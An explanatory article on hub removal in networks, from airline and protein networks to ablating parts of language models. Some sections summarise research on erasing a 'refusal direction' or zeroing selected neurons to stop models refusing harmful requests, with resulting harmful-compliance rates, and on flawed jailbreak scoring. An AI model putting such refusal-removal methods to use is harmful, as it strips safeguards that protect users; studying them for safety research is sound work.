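# Hub removal and the fragility of trained behaviors in neural networks

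## Networks, hubs and what it means to remove part of a model

Hub removal is the deletion of a network's best-connected nodes, which network scientists use to find out how much the network depends on them. When a few nodes hold most of the links, the network usually keeps working after losing many nodes at random but breaks apart after losing a much smaller number of hubs. Researchers run similar experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They switch off a small part of a model and look at what happens to a trained behavior, most often the refusal of harmful requests. Both lines of work bear on whether trained behaviors survive random damage but fail when someone removes a few chosen parts.

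### Nodes, links and hubs

A network is a set of nodes connected by links. *Revealing the structure of the world airline network* (Verma, Araújo and Herrmann, 2014) describes one built from public flight data, with 3,237 airports as nodes and 18,125 direct connections as links. An airport's degree is the number of links it has. Since each link connects two airports, the average degree is about 11, while Frankfurt's is 255. A node whose degree is that far above the average is a hub, and a distribution of degrees is heavy-tailed if such nodes are much more common than they would be in a bell curve.

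Verma and colleagues then simulated closing airports and tracked how many of the rest still belonged to the largest connected cluster. When they closed the airports with the fewest links first, the cluster shrank only in proportion to the closures, because small airports sit at the ends of routes and closing them cuts off no others. When they started from the top of the ranking, the network quickly broke into many small clusters. They also closed airports at random, averaging over 500 runs. Random closure is called random failure, and closure from the top of a ranking is called targeted removal. Albert, Jeong and Barabási drew the same distinction in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, calling the two error and attack. The theoretical limit on how much loss of either kind a network can take is called the percolation threshold.

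Removing hubs from the airline network can also do limited damage. About 75 airports (2.3%) form a dense core in which each belongs to at least 387 triangles of mutually linked airports. Closing the whole core cuts off only 8.5% of the world's airports, because many of the hubs that connect remote regions lie outside it, at the centers of star-shaped local networks. The damage therefore depends on how many nodes are removed and how they are ranked, since ranking airports by triangles selects different ones than ranking them by degree.

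### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, which it updates in a series of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that the model's parts read from and add to. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

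stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward output comes from a block of neurons, often called an MLP, that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

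*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 parts if the parts are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 if they are single feed-forward neurons.

Each part of the model adds its output to a common stream, through which it can reach any part in any later layer. If the parts were airports, each would have a direct flight to every airport downstream. A part's degree, the number of links it has in the wiring diagram, is therefore a poor measure of its importance. Researchers have to rank the parts by something else, such as how much the model's output changes when a part is removed.

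Single neurons are also hard to reason about because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron that matters for refusal may matter for something else too. Much of the research therefore works with directions. A direction is a line in the space of the model's internal activity along which some property varies. If r is a vector of length one along that line and h is the residual stream at some token, the dot product h·r measures how strongly the property is present there. Researchers also work with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Neither directions nor SAE features are guaranteed to capture every way a model represents a property. Barez and colleagues point out that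 even if a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing, the model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

A model acquires its behavior in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on judgments about which of two replies is better, to teach it to answer as an assistant and decline harmful requests. Some models already refuse many harmful requests after pretraining alone. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 159 harmful requests to models that had only been pretrained. Llama-3-8B refused 55% of them and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 61%. At least in these models, later training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse, so an experiment that removes "safety training" may be removing a tendency that was there before it.

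### Ways of removing a part

Ablation means switching off part of a model, or erasing what it contributes, to see what changes. The simplest kind sets the output of a neuron or head to zero. Suppose a neuron's output stays around 5 whatever the input. Setting it to zero removes both the small variations that carry information about the current input and the constant 5 that later layers have adapted to. Those layers then receive inputs unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average output, which removes only the variation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares the two and finds zeroing more aggressive, as expected. Resample ablation substitutes the part's output on another input chosen at random.

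The choice does not always matter. Li and Subramani repeated their zeroing experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, where weights are the numbers a model learns during training. It can remove a whole neuron or only some of the connections into it. Zero is a fairly neutral value for a weight because weights scatter on both sides of it. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing the damaged weights with their overall mean had almost the same effect as zeroing them.

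Erasing a direction removes no neuron and no head. It subtracts from the residual stream whatever lies along r and leaves the rest alone:

h' = h − (h·r)r, where r has length one

A stream of only two numbers can illustrate the operation. Let h = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product h·r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The part of h along r is therefore 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it gives h' = (1.44, −1.08). Nothing remains along r, since h'·r = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, and the component at right angles to r is unchanged. In a real model, the stream has thousands of dimensions, and the operation removes one of them.

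Steering also changes h along r, but it does so by adding a fixed vector, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the same h becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its reading along r rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Erasure leaves a vector with no component along r, such as (4, −3), unchanged, while steering moves it by the same amount as any other. Erasure therefore tests whether a behavior needs the direction, and steering tests whether a push along the direction is enough to produce the behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, erasing what they call the refusal direction to stop refusals and adding it to provoke them. Suppressing refusal by steering hard in the opposite direction doesn't remove anything, so it is weak evidence about hubs.

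### Three measurements

Every experiment of this kind needs three measurements. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share that get a usable harmful answer. General ability is the model's score on ordinary tests. Arditi and colleagues' tests included MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

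A damaged model that stops refusing harmful requests does not always answer them, since it can also produce nonsense, change the subject or give a vague reply. A common scoring method misses this difference because it searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied this method to an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. When a second model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing, the count was 4 of 150. The disagreement alone doesn't show that either count is right, but Nguyen and colleagues also read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

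Damaging the model itself can also change how it responds to harmful requests while rarely making its replies harmful. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) removed 50 neurons and changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but only three of the replies were harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives a reason to expect this result. It found that methods that get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less capable, so a model that stops refusing may no longer be able to help.

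### The matched random control

Removing any part of a network does harm, so a fall in refusals after deleting ten thousand chosen neurons means little unless it is compared with the effect of deleting ten thousand random ones. Yu and colleagues searched each model for a small set of neurons, less than 1% of the candidates, that could produce refusals without the rest of the feed-forward neurons. They set these neurons to zero, and then zeroed a random set with the same number of neurons in each weight matrix.

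| Model | Measurement | Intact | Chosen neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | 55.3% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| | Harmful compliance rate | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | Harmful compliance rate | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal rate | 35.8% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | Harmful compliance rate | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

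(The two rates for the intact Llama add up to more than 100% because Yu and colleagues used a different judge for each.)

Removing the chosen neurons had a larger effect than removing random ones in all three models, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Qwen, harmful compliance rose by 56 points when the chosen neurons were removed and by 31 points when random neurons were removed, so more than half of the apparent effect did not depend on careful selection. In Llama, removing random neurons eliminated nearly a third of the refusals but barely changed harmful compliance, so the first two measurements again gave different results.

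Li and Subramani turn the comparison into a formula. They draw the random set from outside the chosen one, match it in number and in type of part, and compute

necessity = (score with random set removed − score with chosen set removed) / score of the intact model

With Yu and colleagues' refusal rates as the score, this measure is 0.68 for Llama and 0.36 for Qwen. The fraction of refusals that disappeared, which does not control for random removal, is 1.00 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen, so it barely distinguishes the two models.

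Even that comparison rests on a single random draw per model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) shows why one draw is weak evidence. Its random sets were all the same size but did very uneven damage, because a set occasionally included a neuron that the whole model depends on. The spread in damage kept growing as more sets were drawn. Qwen's large loss under random removal could mean that its refusals are fragile or that the one draw was unlucky, and it would take many more draws to distinguish the two.

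A random control doesn't show whether the removal damaged refusal in particular or damaged everything. Closing Frankfurt airport disrupts travel to many destinations, and removing part of a model can likewise damage many abilities. For a trained behavior, the important measure is selectivity, meaning how much a removal damages that behavior while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Selectivity can be high. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed five attention heads and cut scores on mathematics tests by up to 60%, with little loss on unrelated tasks.

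Removing the parts that matter most for one task can hurt that task barely more than removing the parts that matter most for other tasks. Li and Subramani located the most important attention heads and feed-forward blocks for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. In most cases, removing these parts hurt the task more than removing a matched random set. But with one of the two ranking methods, removing a task's own parts lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the parts chosen for the other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily and consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Removal was much more selective when Li and Subramani ranked single neurons instead, but the neurons that mattered varied between examples of the same task.

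## Why heavy-tailed networks survive random loss and break when hubs go

The airline network, which breaks up quickly when its best-connected airports close, fits a pattern that Albert and colleagues described in 2000. They compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes, 20,000 links and an average degree of 4. One was a random graph, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, and nearly all its nodes had a degree close to 4. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This rule, called preferential attachment, produces a power law: the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−α). Here α = 3, so nodes with twice the degree are eight times rarer. In the random graph, the share of nodes falls much faster as degree increases, and a node with 100 links practically never occurs.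 Network scientists call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law.

Albert and colleagues first measured the diameter, which they define as the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the diameter unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Most nodes have few links, so random removal nearly always hits nodes that few shortest paths run through. In the random graph, the diameter rose slowly, by about the same amount whichever nodes they removed.

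They then tracked the largest connected cluster. Under targeted removal, the scale-free network broke into small pieces once about 18% of its nodes were gone. Under random removal, its main cluster shrank gradually as nodes dropped off one by one, with only a faint sign of a breaking point near 75%. For the random graph, they reported a breaking point of about 28% under both kinds of removal, though the theory below shows that this is far too low for random removal.

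Two real networks behaved like the scale-free model. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the diameter, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The Internet map broke into fragments after targeted removal of about 3% of its nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages did so after 6.7%.

### A formula for the breaking point

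Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out in the same year how much random loss a network can take, given only its degrees. The quantity that matters is

K = (average of the squared degrees) / (average degree)

A random link leads to a node with probability proportional to the node's degree, so a node with 200 links is reached 100 times as often as a node with two. The average degree of nodes reached this way, K, can be much larger than the ordinary average. One of the node's links is the one just followed, which leaves K − 1 new links on average. If K − 1 is greater than one, the cluster of nodes reached by following links keeps growing through the network. If it is less than one, the cluster soon stops growing. A giant component therefore exists when K is greater than 2, a condition that Molloy and Reed had already derived in another way.

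Now remove a fraction p of the nodes at random. Each onward link still leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − p, so the cluster keeps growing as long as (K − 1)(1 − p) is greater than one. The giant component disappears at

p = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

A randomly wired network with 9,900 nodes of degree 2 and 100 hubs of degree 200 has an average degree of (9,900 × 2 + 100 × 200)/10,000 = 3.98. The average squared degree is (9,900 × 4 + 100 × 40,000)/10,000 = 403.96, and the hubs account for 400 of that. Their ratio, K, is about 101.5, so random removal has to take out 1 − 1/100.5, or about 99%, of the nodes before the giant component disappears.

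Cohen, Erez and colleagues explained a year later, in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, that removing the hubs has two effects. It takes the largest degrees out of the average, and it cuts every link between a hub and a surviving node. In the example, the hubs hold 20,000 of the 39,800 link ends, or 50.3%, so each of a survivor's two links has a 49.7% chance of leading to another survivor. A survivor reached through one link has only one other link to follow, so the average number of onward links is now 0.497 and K is about 1.5. Because K is below 2, removing 1% of the nodes has destroyed the giant component. Only short chains remain, and a randomly chosen survivor belongs to a cluster of about three nodes on average.

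The same arithmetic applies to the random graph of Albert and colleagues. With an average degree of 4, its average squared degree is 20, so K is 5 and the giant component survives until random removal has taken 75% of the nodes. Their figure of 28% therefore cannot be right for random loss. Targeted removal breaks the network sooner, even though it has no real hubs. Deleting every node with five or more links, about 37% of the total, brings K just below 2.

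For a power law, the result depends on α. If α is 3 or less, K grows without limit as the network gets larger, because larger hubs appear and their squared degrees dominate the average. The breaking point under random loss then approaches 100%. Cohen and colleagues put α at about 2.5 for the Internet and concluded that more than 99% of its nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke apart. In their simulations with α = 3.5, the breaking point was only about 50%. For targeted removal, their equation gives a breaking point of 5.6% when α is 2.5 and the smallest degree is one.

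| Network | K | Random loss that destroys the giant component | Targeted loss that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 nodes of degree 2 and 100 of degree 200 | 101.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Random graph with average degree 4 | 5 | 75% | about 37% |
| Power law with α = 2.5 and a million nodes | about 100 | about 99% | about 6% |

A network can fragment badly long before random loss reaches its breaking point. In the worked example, removing half the nodes at random leaves 56% of the survivors in the giant component, and removing 90% leaves only 11%. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* raises this objection to the claims about the Internet. In a finite power-law network with many nodes of degree one, random loss of half the nodes leaves only about a quarter of the survivors connected, and the giant component is gone by the time 90% have failed. The breaking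 point also depends on where the degree distribution tapers off. *Network robustness and fragility* calculates that a power-law network with an exponent of 2.5 and a taper at degrees of around 100 can lose a little over 80% of its nodes before it breaks apart, not 99%. For such reasons, some researchers prefer to add up the size of the largest cluster over the whole course of the removal, a measure described in *Network resilience* (2020).

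An attacker needs only partial knowledge of the hubs. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* considers a network whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5. If the attacker knows each of the most connected 1% of nodes with a probability of only 0.2, the share of nodes that must be removed to break the network falls from 100% to about 25%.

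Removing hubs can also make a network vulnerable to random loss that it would otherwise survive. Eckhoff and Mörters (2014), in *Vulnerability of robust preferential attachment networks*, proved this for networks that grow by preferential attachment, where the oldest nodes tend to have the most links. When α is 3 or below, such a network keeps a giant component under any random loss short of total. If even an arbitrarily small share of the oldest nodes is removed first, the giant component can survive that removal, but a large enough random loss will then destroy it. A test that removes hubs and still finds a giant component may therefore miss that the network has become less tolerant of random loss.

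Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, re-examined the proofs and simulations and concluded that the basic results hold but are "much less striking than generally thought". They found that the gap between random and targeted removal is not so large and has simple explanations. The random graph in the table partly supports them, since removing its highest-degree nodes first still halves the breaking point even though it has no hubs.

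In a network as uneven as the one in the worked example, the damage depends on which links are deleted, not just how many. Removing the 100 hubs deletes about 75% of all links, but deleting the same number at random would leave K at about 26, far above 2.

### Ranking once or after every removal

Targeted removal needs a ranking of nodes, and the ranking goes out of date as soon as the first node is removed. Suppose most of the fifth-ranked node's links are to the four nodes above it. Once those four are gone, it may have hardly any links left, but it is still the next to be removed if the list is fixed. A node with a modest degree may by then have become the only bridge between two large clusters.

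Holme, Kim and colleagues, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, compared removing nodes in a fixed order with re-ranking the remaining nodes after every removal. They ranked nodes by degree and by betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. A node with few links can have high betweenness if it joins two parts of the network. The recalculated rankings often did more harm than the fixed ones on several model networks, a network of physicists who had co-written papers and a map of Internet traffic. *Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* (2013) also found recalculation more damaging. On real networks, removing nodes by betweenness was the most efficient strategy in every case but one, an e-mail network attacked from a fixed list.

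Recalculating the ranking of nodes after each removal does not always do more damage. *Vulnerability of weighted networks* examined a network whose links carry different weights and found that each removal barely changed the ranking. On measures that took the weights into account, following the initial ranking did about as much damage as following an updated one. Still, an experiment that ranks the parts once and finds little damage has tested only one strategy, and another may do more damage.

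### How common are power laws?

The theory attracted attention partly because researchers had reported power laws in so many kinds of networks. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, looked for them in 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. They fitted a power law to the upper end of each degree distribution, checked whether the fit was plausible and compared it with alternatives. Only 4% of the data sets met their strictest standard for a scale-free network, and 49% met none of their standards. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees form a bell curve, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases.

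Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, use a looser definition and find that scale-free networks are not nearly so rare. They count a distribution that departs from a pure power law as scale-free if its tail keeps the same exponent, on the grounds that real data are noisy and never follow the pure form. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that the controversy is partly about terminology and that adjusting the terms somewhat would help.

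Whether a network follows a power law matters less for hub removal than for theories of how networks grow. The formula needs only a large K to give a high breaking point under random loss, and the worked example has just two kinds of node and no power law. A log-normal distribution with an average degree of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale has a K of about 38, which puts the breaking point under random loss at about 97%. However, a log-normal network lacks the guarantee that the breaking point keeps rising towards 100% as the network grows.

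Broido and Clauset's comparison with the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, is more damaging to the hub account. The exponential fit better than the power law in 41% of the data sets and worse in 33%. Many real networks may have no hubs worth targeting, so anyone who expects a network to be fragile to hub removal has to measure its degrees first. Importance scores in language models also have to be measured, because whether those models have hubs is an open empirical question.

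### The same degrees with different wiring

The formula also assumes that links join nodes at random once the degrees are given. In a rearranged version of the worked example, every hub links to the 99 other hubs and has 101 links to nodes of degree 2. Of those nodes, 5,049 link only to hubs, and the other 4,851 form one long chain with a hub at each end. Every node has the same degree as before, but removing all the hubs now leaves the chain whole, and it contains 49% of the remaining nodes. Randomly removing even a few nodes, however, cuts the chain into pieces.

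Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that networks with identical degrees can differ in fragility, using the Internet as their main case. A companion paper, *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, uses a score that multiplies the degrees at the two ends of each link and adds up the results, so the score is high when hubs link to other hubs. It concludes that power-law degrees do not imply central hubs that hold the network together unless the score is also high.

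Other work suggests that links between similar nodes can protect a network. *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient* reports that, for given power-law degrees, a network best tolerates hub removal when nodes link mostly to others of similar degree, forming layers. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* may explain why no simple rule has emerged. It reports simulations on rewired versions of three Internet maps, in which failures spread as traffic shifted to the remaining nodes. Robustness did not rise or fall steadily with the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other, and the degrees alone did not determine it.

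Some networks of words change little under either kind of removal. *The Structure of Phonological Networks Across Multiple Languages* (Arbesman, Strogatz and Vitevitch, 2009) studied networks in which two words are linked if they differ by a single sound, as "sand" and "hand" do. In networks for English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hawaiian and Basque, up to 5% of the words were removed, either at random or starting with the most connected. The average path length hardly changed in any of them. This may be because well-connected words mostly link to other well-connected words, but these networks also have thinner tails than a power law and so lack extreme hubs. The test was also mild. Only 34% of the English words belong to the largest cluster to begin with, and the average path length counts only pairs of words that still have a path between them, so a network can lose connections without any increase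 in this measure.

### Why are hub proteins essential?

*Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong and colleagues, 2001) compared the position of yeast proteins in a network with what happened to the cell when each was missing. The nodes were proteins, the links were physical interactions between them, and a protein counted as essential if yeast died without it. The share of essential proteins rose with the number of links, with a correlation of 0.75. Highly connected proteins were about three times as likely to be essential as those with few links. Jeong and colleagues took this as a sign that hubs hold the network together and that the cell dies when the network breaks up.

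He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed an explanation that needs no such role. Suppose a small share of interactions is vital in itself, so that losing either partner kills the cell. A protein with many links is then more likely to take part in at least one vital interaction, just as someone with many lottery tickets is more likely to hold a winning one. In a network of 4,126 yeast proteins, He and Zhang counted 807 interactions between two essential proteins. When they rewired the links at random 10,000 times and kept every protein's degree the same, the average was 593. From the excess, they estimated that about 3% of interactions are vital. The chance that a protein with k links is essential is then

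1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)^k

where a = 0.029 is the chance that any one interaction is vital and b = 0.126 is the chance that the protein is essential for some other reason. This gives 15% for a protein with one link and 35% for a protein with ten, and the predictions matched the yeast data well for proteins with up to ten links.

Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008) tested both accounts on six versions of the yeast network and rejected them in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*. Removing the essential proteins did no more damage to connectivity than removing the same number of nonessential proteins with the same degrees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cell dies because the network loses connectivity. He and Zhang's account, in which vital interactions are scattered at random, implies that two proteins that do not interact should be essential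 independently of each other. But when such pairs shared partners, they tended to be either both essential or both nonessential. Zotenko and colleagues concluded that most essential hubs belong to dense groups of proteins that carry out a vital function together. Among hubs outside those groups, only 13% to 35% were essential, depending on the network, which is little more than the average for all proteins.

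The correlation may partly reflect how researchers collect data. Biologists study essential proteins more, and so find more of their interactions. In one of the six networks, which came entirely from an automated screen, the link between degree and essentiality was weak. But that network was also by far the smallest, with 400 proteins, so it cannot settle the question. The dispute shows that in experiments on other systems, a lethal removal is poor evidence of a structural hub, because the removed part may simply belong to a group that does something vital.

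### Losing function while staying connected

The breaking points above all concern connectivity, because network scientists usually define robustness as a network's ability to stay connected. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, acknowledges that robustness nearly always depends on what flows through the network as well, but does not cover this. In a language model, the flow is what matters, because removing an attention head leaves the residual stream in place and the remaining parts can still reach one another. Any damage therefore has to appear in the model's behavior.

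Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026) separate the two kinds of damage in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, which simulates 1,000 neurons that send each other brief electrical pulses and have a heavy-tailed distribution of links. They removed the most-linked 7.5% of excitatory neurons (those that make their targets more likely to fire). For comparison, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random from one copy of the network. From another copy they removed only random links, as many as were lost with the hubs. The neurons averaged about 20 outgoing links each, so even the network without hubs almost certainly stayed connected.

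Jagdev and colleagues then stimulated 20 neurons for 25 milliseconds and recorded how the rest responded. In the intact network, activity peaked at about 50 pulses per second per neuron, 50 milliseconds after the stimulus began. Removing neurons at random lowered the peak slightly, and removing links at random lowered it to about 38. Removing the hubs lowered it to about 10 and delayed it by 50 milliseconds. Since removing as many links at random did much less harm, the number of missing links explains only a small part of the loss.

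On another measure, removing hubs did only slightly more damage than removing random links. Jagdev and colleagues scored how well the neurons fired in rhythm when driven only by random noise. The best score was about 20 for the intact network, 17 after random removal of neurons, 13 after random removal of links and 11 after removal of the hubs. The extra loss from removing hubs is therefore 6 points against a control matched only on the number of neurons, but 2 points against one matched on the number of links. These figures come from an idealized network and a single removal fraction, but they show how much the apparent importance of hubs can depend on the choice of control and the function measured.

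## Whether language models have hubs

Researchers have to decide what counts as a node or a link in a language model, and the same model can have hubs under one definition and none under another. In an airline network, by contrast, the links are the direct flights between airports, which exist before anyone studies the network.

### Three ways to draw the network

The most literal method treats every weight as a link. Every neuron in a feed-forward block then has the same degree, so none is a hub. Dropping the small weights would make the degrees unequal, but they would then depend on the researcher's cutoff. Even a neuron with large weights has little influence if it is rarely active.

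Another method links two nodes if their activity rises and falls together as the model reads a text. Neuroscientists map brain networks from scans in the same way. But two nodes can be correlated without either influencing the other, just as two airports can be busy on the same days without a flight between them.

Researchers can also remove one node and link it to every later node whose activity changes as a result. These links do reflect influence, but they take a lot of computation to measure because every node needs its own set of runs. The number of links also depends on how large a change must be to count.

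### Counting effects in a model of cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured such effects in Geneformer, a transformer that takes a cell's active genes as input instead of the words of a text. Geneformer has the same basic design as a language model, but the networks found in the two need not be similar.

The nodes were SAE features. Kendiukhov took the 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to study and set each one to zero in 20 cells. He then ran the rest of the model and compared the features at layers 6, 11 and 17 with their values in the unmodified run. He counted a later feature as linked if its activity shifted consistently and by more than half a standard deviation. This gave 1,393,850 links, or 343 per feature on average. The median was 284, eight features had no links, and the most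 connected feature had 2,138. Seventy-two features, 1.8% of the total, had more than 1,000 links each.

Kendiukhov calls this distribution heavy-tailed and reminiscent of scale-free networks, but the link counts show only a weak resemblance. The best-connected feature has about six times the average number of links, while Frankfurt has 23 times the airline average and the hubs in the worked example have 50 times their network's average. Even if all 72 top features had 2,138 links each, they would hold only 11% of the total. The individual counts for the top 20 put the share of all 72 between 6% and 7.3%, whereas 1% of the nodes in the worked example held half of all link ends.

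Removing all 72 features would therefore leave more than 92% of the links. The network is also so dense that it would not need hubs to stay connected after random losses. By the formula for the breaking point, a network in which every node had 343 links could lose more than 99% of its nodes at random before breaking apart. It is also unclear what breaking apart would mean for this network, since all its links run from layer 5 to a later layer.

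The counts also depend on the measurement. In an earlier experiment, Kendiukhov traced 30 features and found an average of 1,737 links each, five times as many as in the later experiment. It used 200 cells instead of 20 and traced links into 12 later layers instead of three. Most of the difference comes from the number of layers, because the average per layer was 145 links in the earlier experiment and 114 in the later one. Some of the rest may come from the extra cells, which make small effects easier to detect, or from the choice of features, since Kendiukhov picked the 30 from those that best matched known biology.

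Some of the links may involve no computation. The residual stream carries its contents forward, so erasing a feature at layer 5 also removes it from the stream at layer 6. Any feature there that responds to a similar direction will change, even if nothing between the two layers used the erased feature. Half of the links lead to layer 6, and only 18% lead to layer 17.

Picking features that researchers can interpret is a poor way to find the well-connected ones. Eight of the 20 features with the most links match no known biological process, although 54% of all features match at least one. Kendiukhov suggests that the model may be fragile to the removal of hubs but robust to the removal of the many features with few links. He did not test this. He removed features in groups of three, but he chose them for their shared biology rather than their number of links.

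### Removing the most correlated coordinates

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built networks from correlations and then removed the hubs. Their nodes, which they call neurons, are the coordinates of the residual stream (the numbers that make up its vector) at a single layer. They recorded each coordinate's value at every token as a model read a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, then computed the correlation between every pair of coordinates. A coordinate has a high degree if it moves together with many others.

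Zheng and colleagues used these correlations to predict perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In three small models, the correlations explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity between texts, while the activity of the coordinates explained only 39% to 43%.

The best-connected coordinates were also mostly the same from text to text. In two Qwen2.5 models, Zheng and colleagues listed the 50 coordinates with the highest average degree. Nearly 40 of them were hubs in every text.

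They then set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 14 billion parameters. That is about nine coordinates in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. Zeroing a random 1% reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by less than 1%, while zeroing the 1% with the strongest activity reduced it by at least 20%. Zeroing the 1% with the highest degree reduced accuracy the most in every model, by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% from the smallest model to the largest.

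These losses are almost certainly percentages of each model's original score, not percentage points. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 32% on MMLU in a separate experiment, so it could hardly lose 45.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2% in that experiment, and losing 66.6% of that would leave 23.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored just over 51% after a different removal lowered its score by 11.73%. If that figure is relative, the model must have started at about 58%, and losing 57.5% of that would also leave about 25%.

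On this reading, all five models scored close to chance after the removal. Larger models lost more because they started from higher scores, so their larger losses don't show that they depend more on hubs. If every model had fallen to exactly 25%, the original scores would have been about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which is a plausible series for models of increasing size. If every damaged model scores at chance, the test also can't show whether a smaller removal would have been enough.

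In the different removal just mentioned, Zheng and colleagues zeroed the lowest-degree coordinates first. Zeroing the lowest 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 2.86%, and zeroing the lowest quarter caused the 11.73% loss. Accuracy stayed above chance until about half of the coordinates were zeroed. The contrast with zeroing the top 1% resembles the contrast between removing small airports and removing large ones, and is the clearest sign of hubs in any of these experiments on language models.

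Even so, the damage may not come from lost links. Every part of the model can write to a given coordinate of the residual stream, and every later part can read what was written. Zeroing that coordinate in a middle layer erases everything earlier parts wrote there. Mean ablation would have shown how much of the damage comes from losing constant values.

One hint of specialization comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found a coordinate in Qwen2.5-0.5B where changing the value altered 3.57 times as many answers in science and mathematics as in the social sciences. They found it by searching through individual coordinates, and such a search will turn up some uneven effects by chance.

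### Weights and neurons that a model cannot lose

Other researchers have looked for indispensable parts without first representing the model as a network. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reported in 2024 that removing a single weight can increase a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that the earlier paper had identified. Perplexity rose drastically in all five models they tested, including a 3,663-fold increase in OLMo-1B, a small open model. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, fell from 60.7% to 27.0%.

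Most of these weights are in the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output into the residual stream, where they produce extremely large values. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest of these values in each of 1,000 text samples. But size alone does not identify such weights. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, they found no measurable effect. A graph of a model built from its largest weights could therefore show the wrong hubs.

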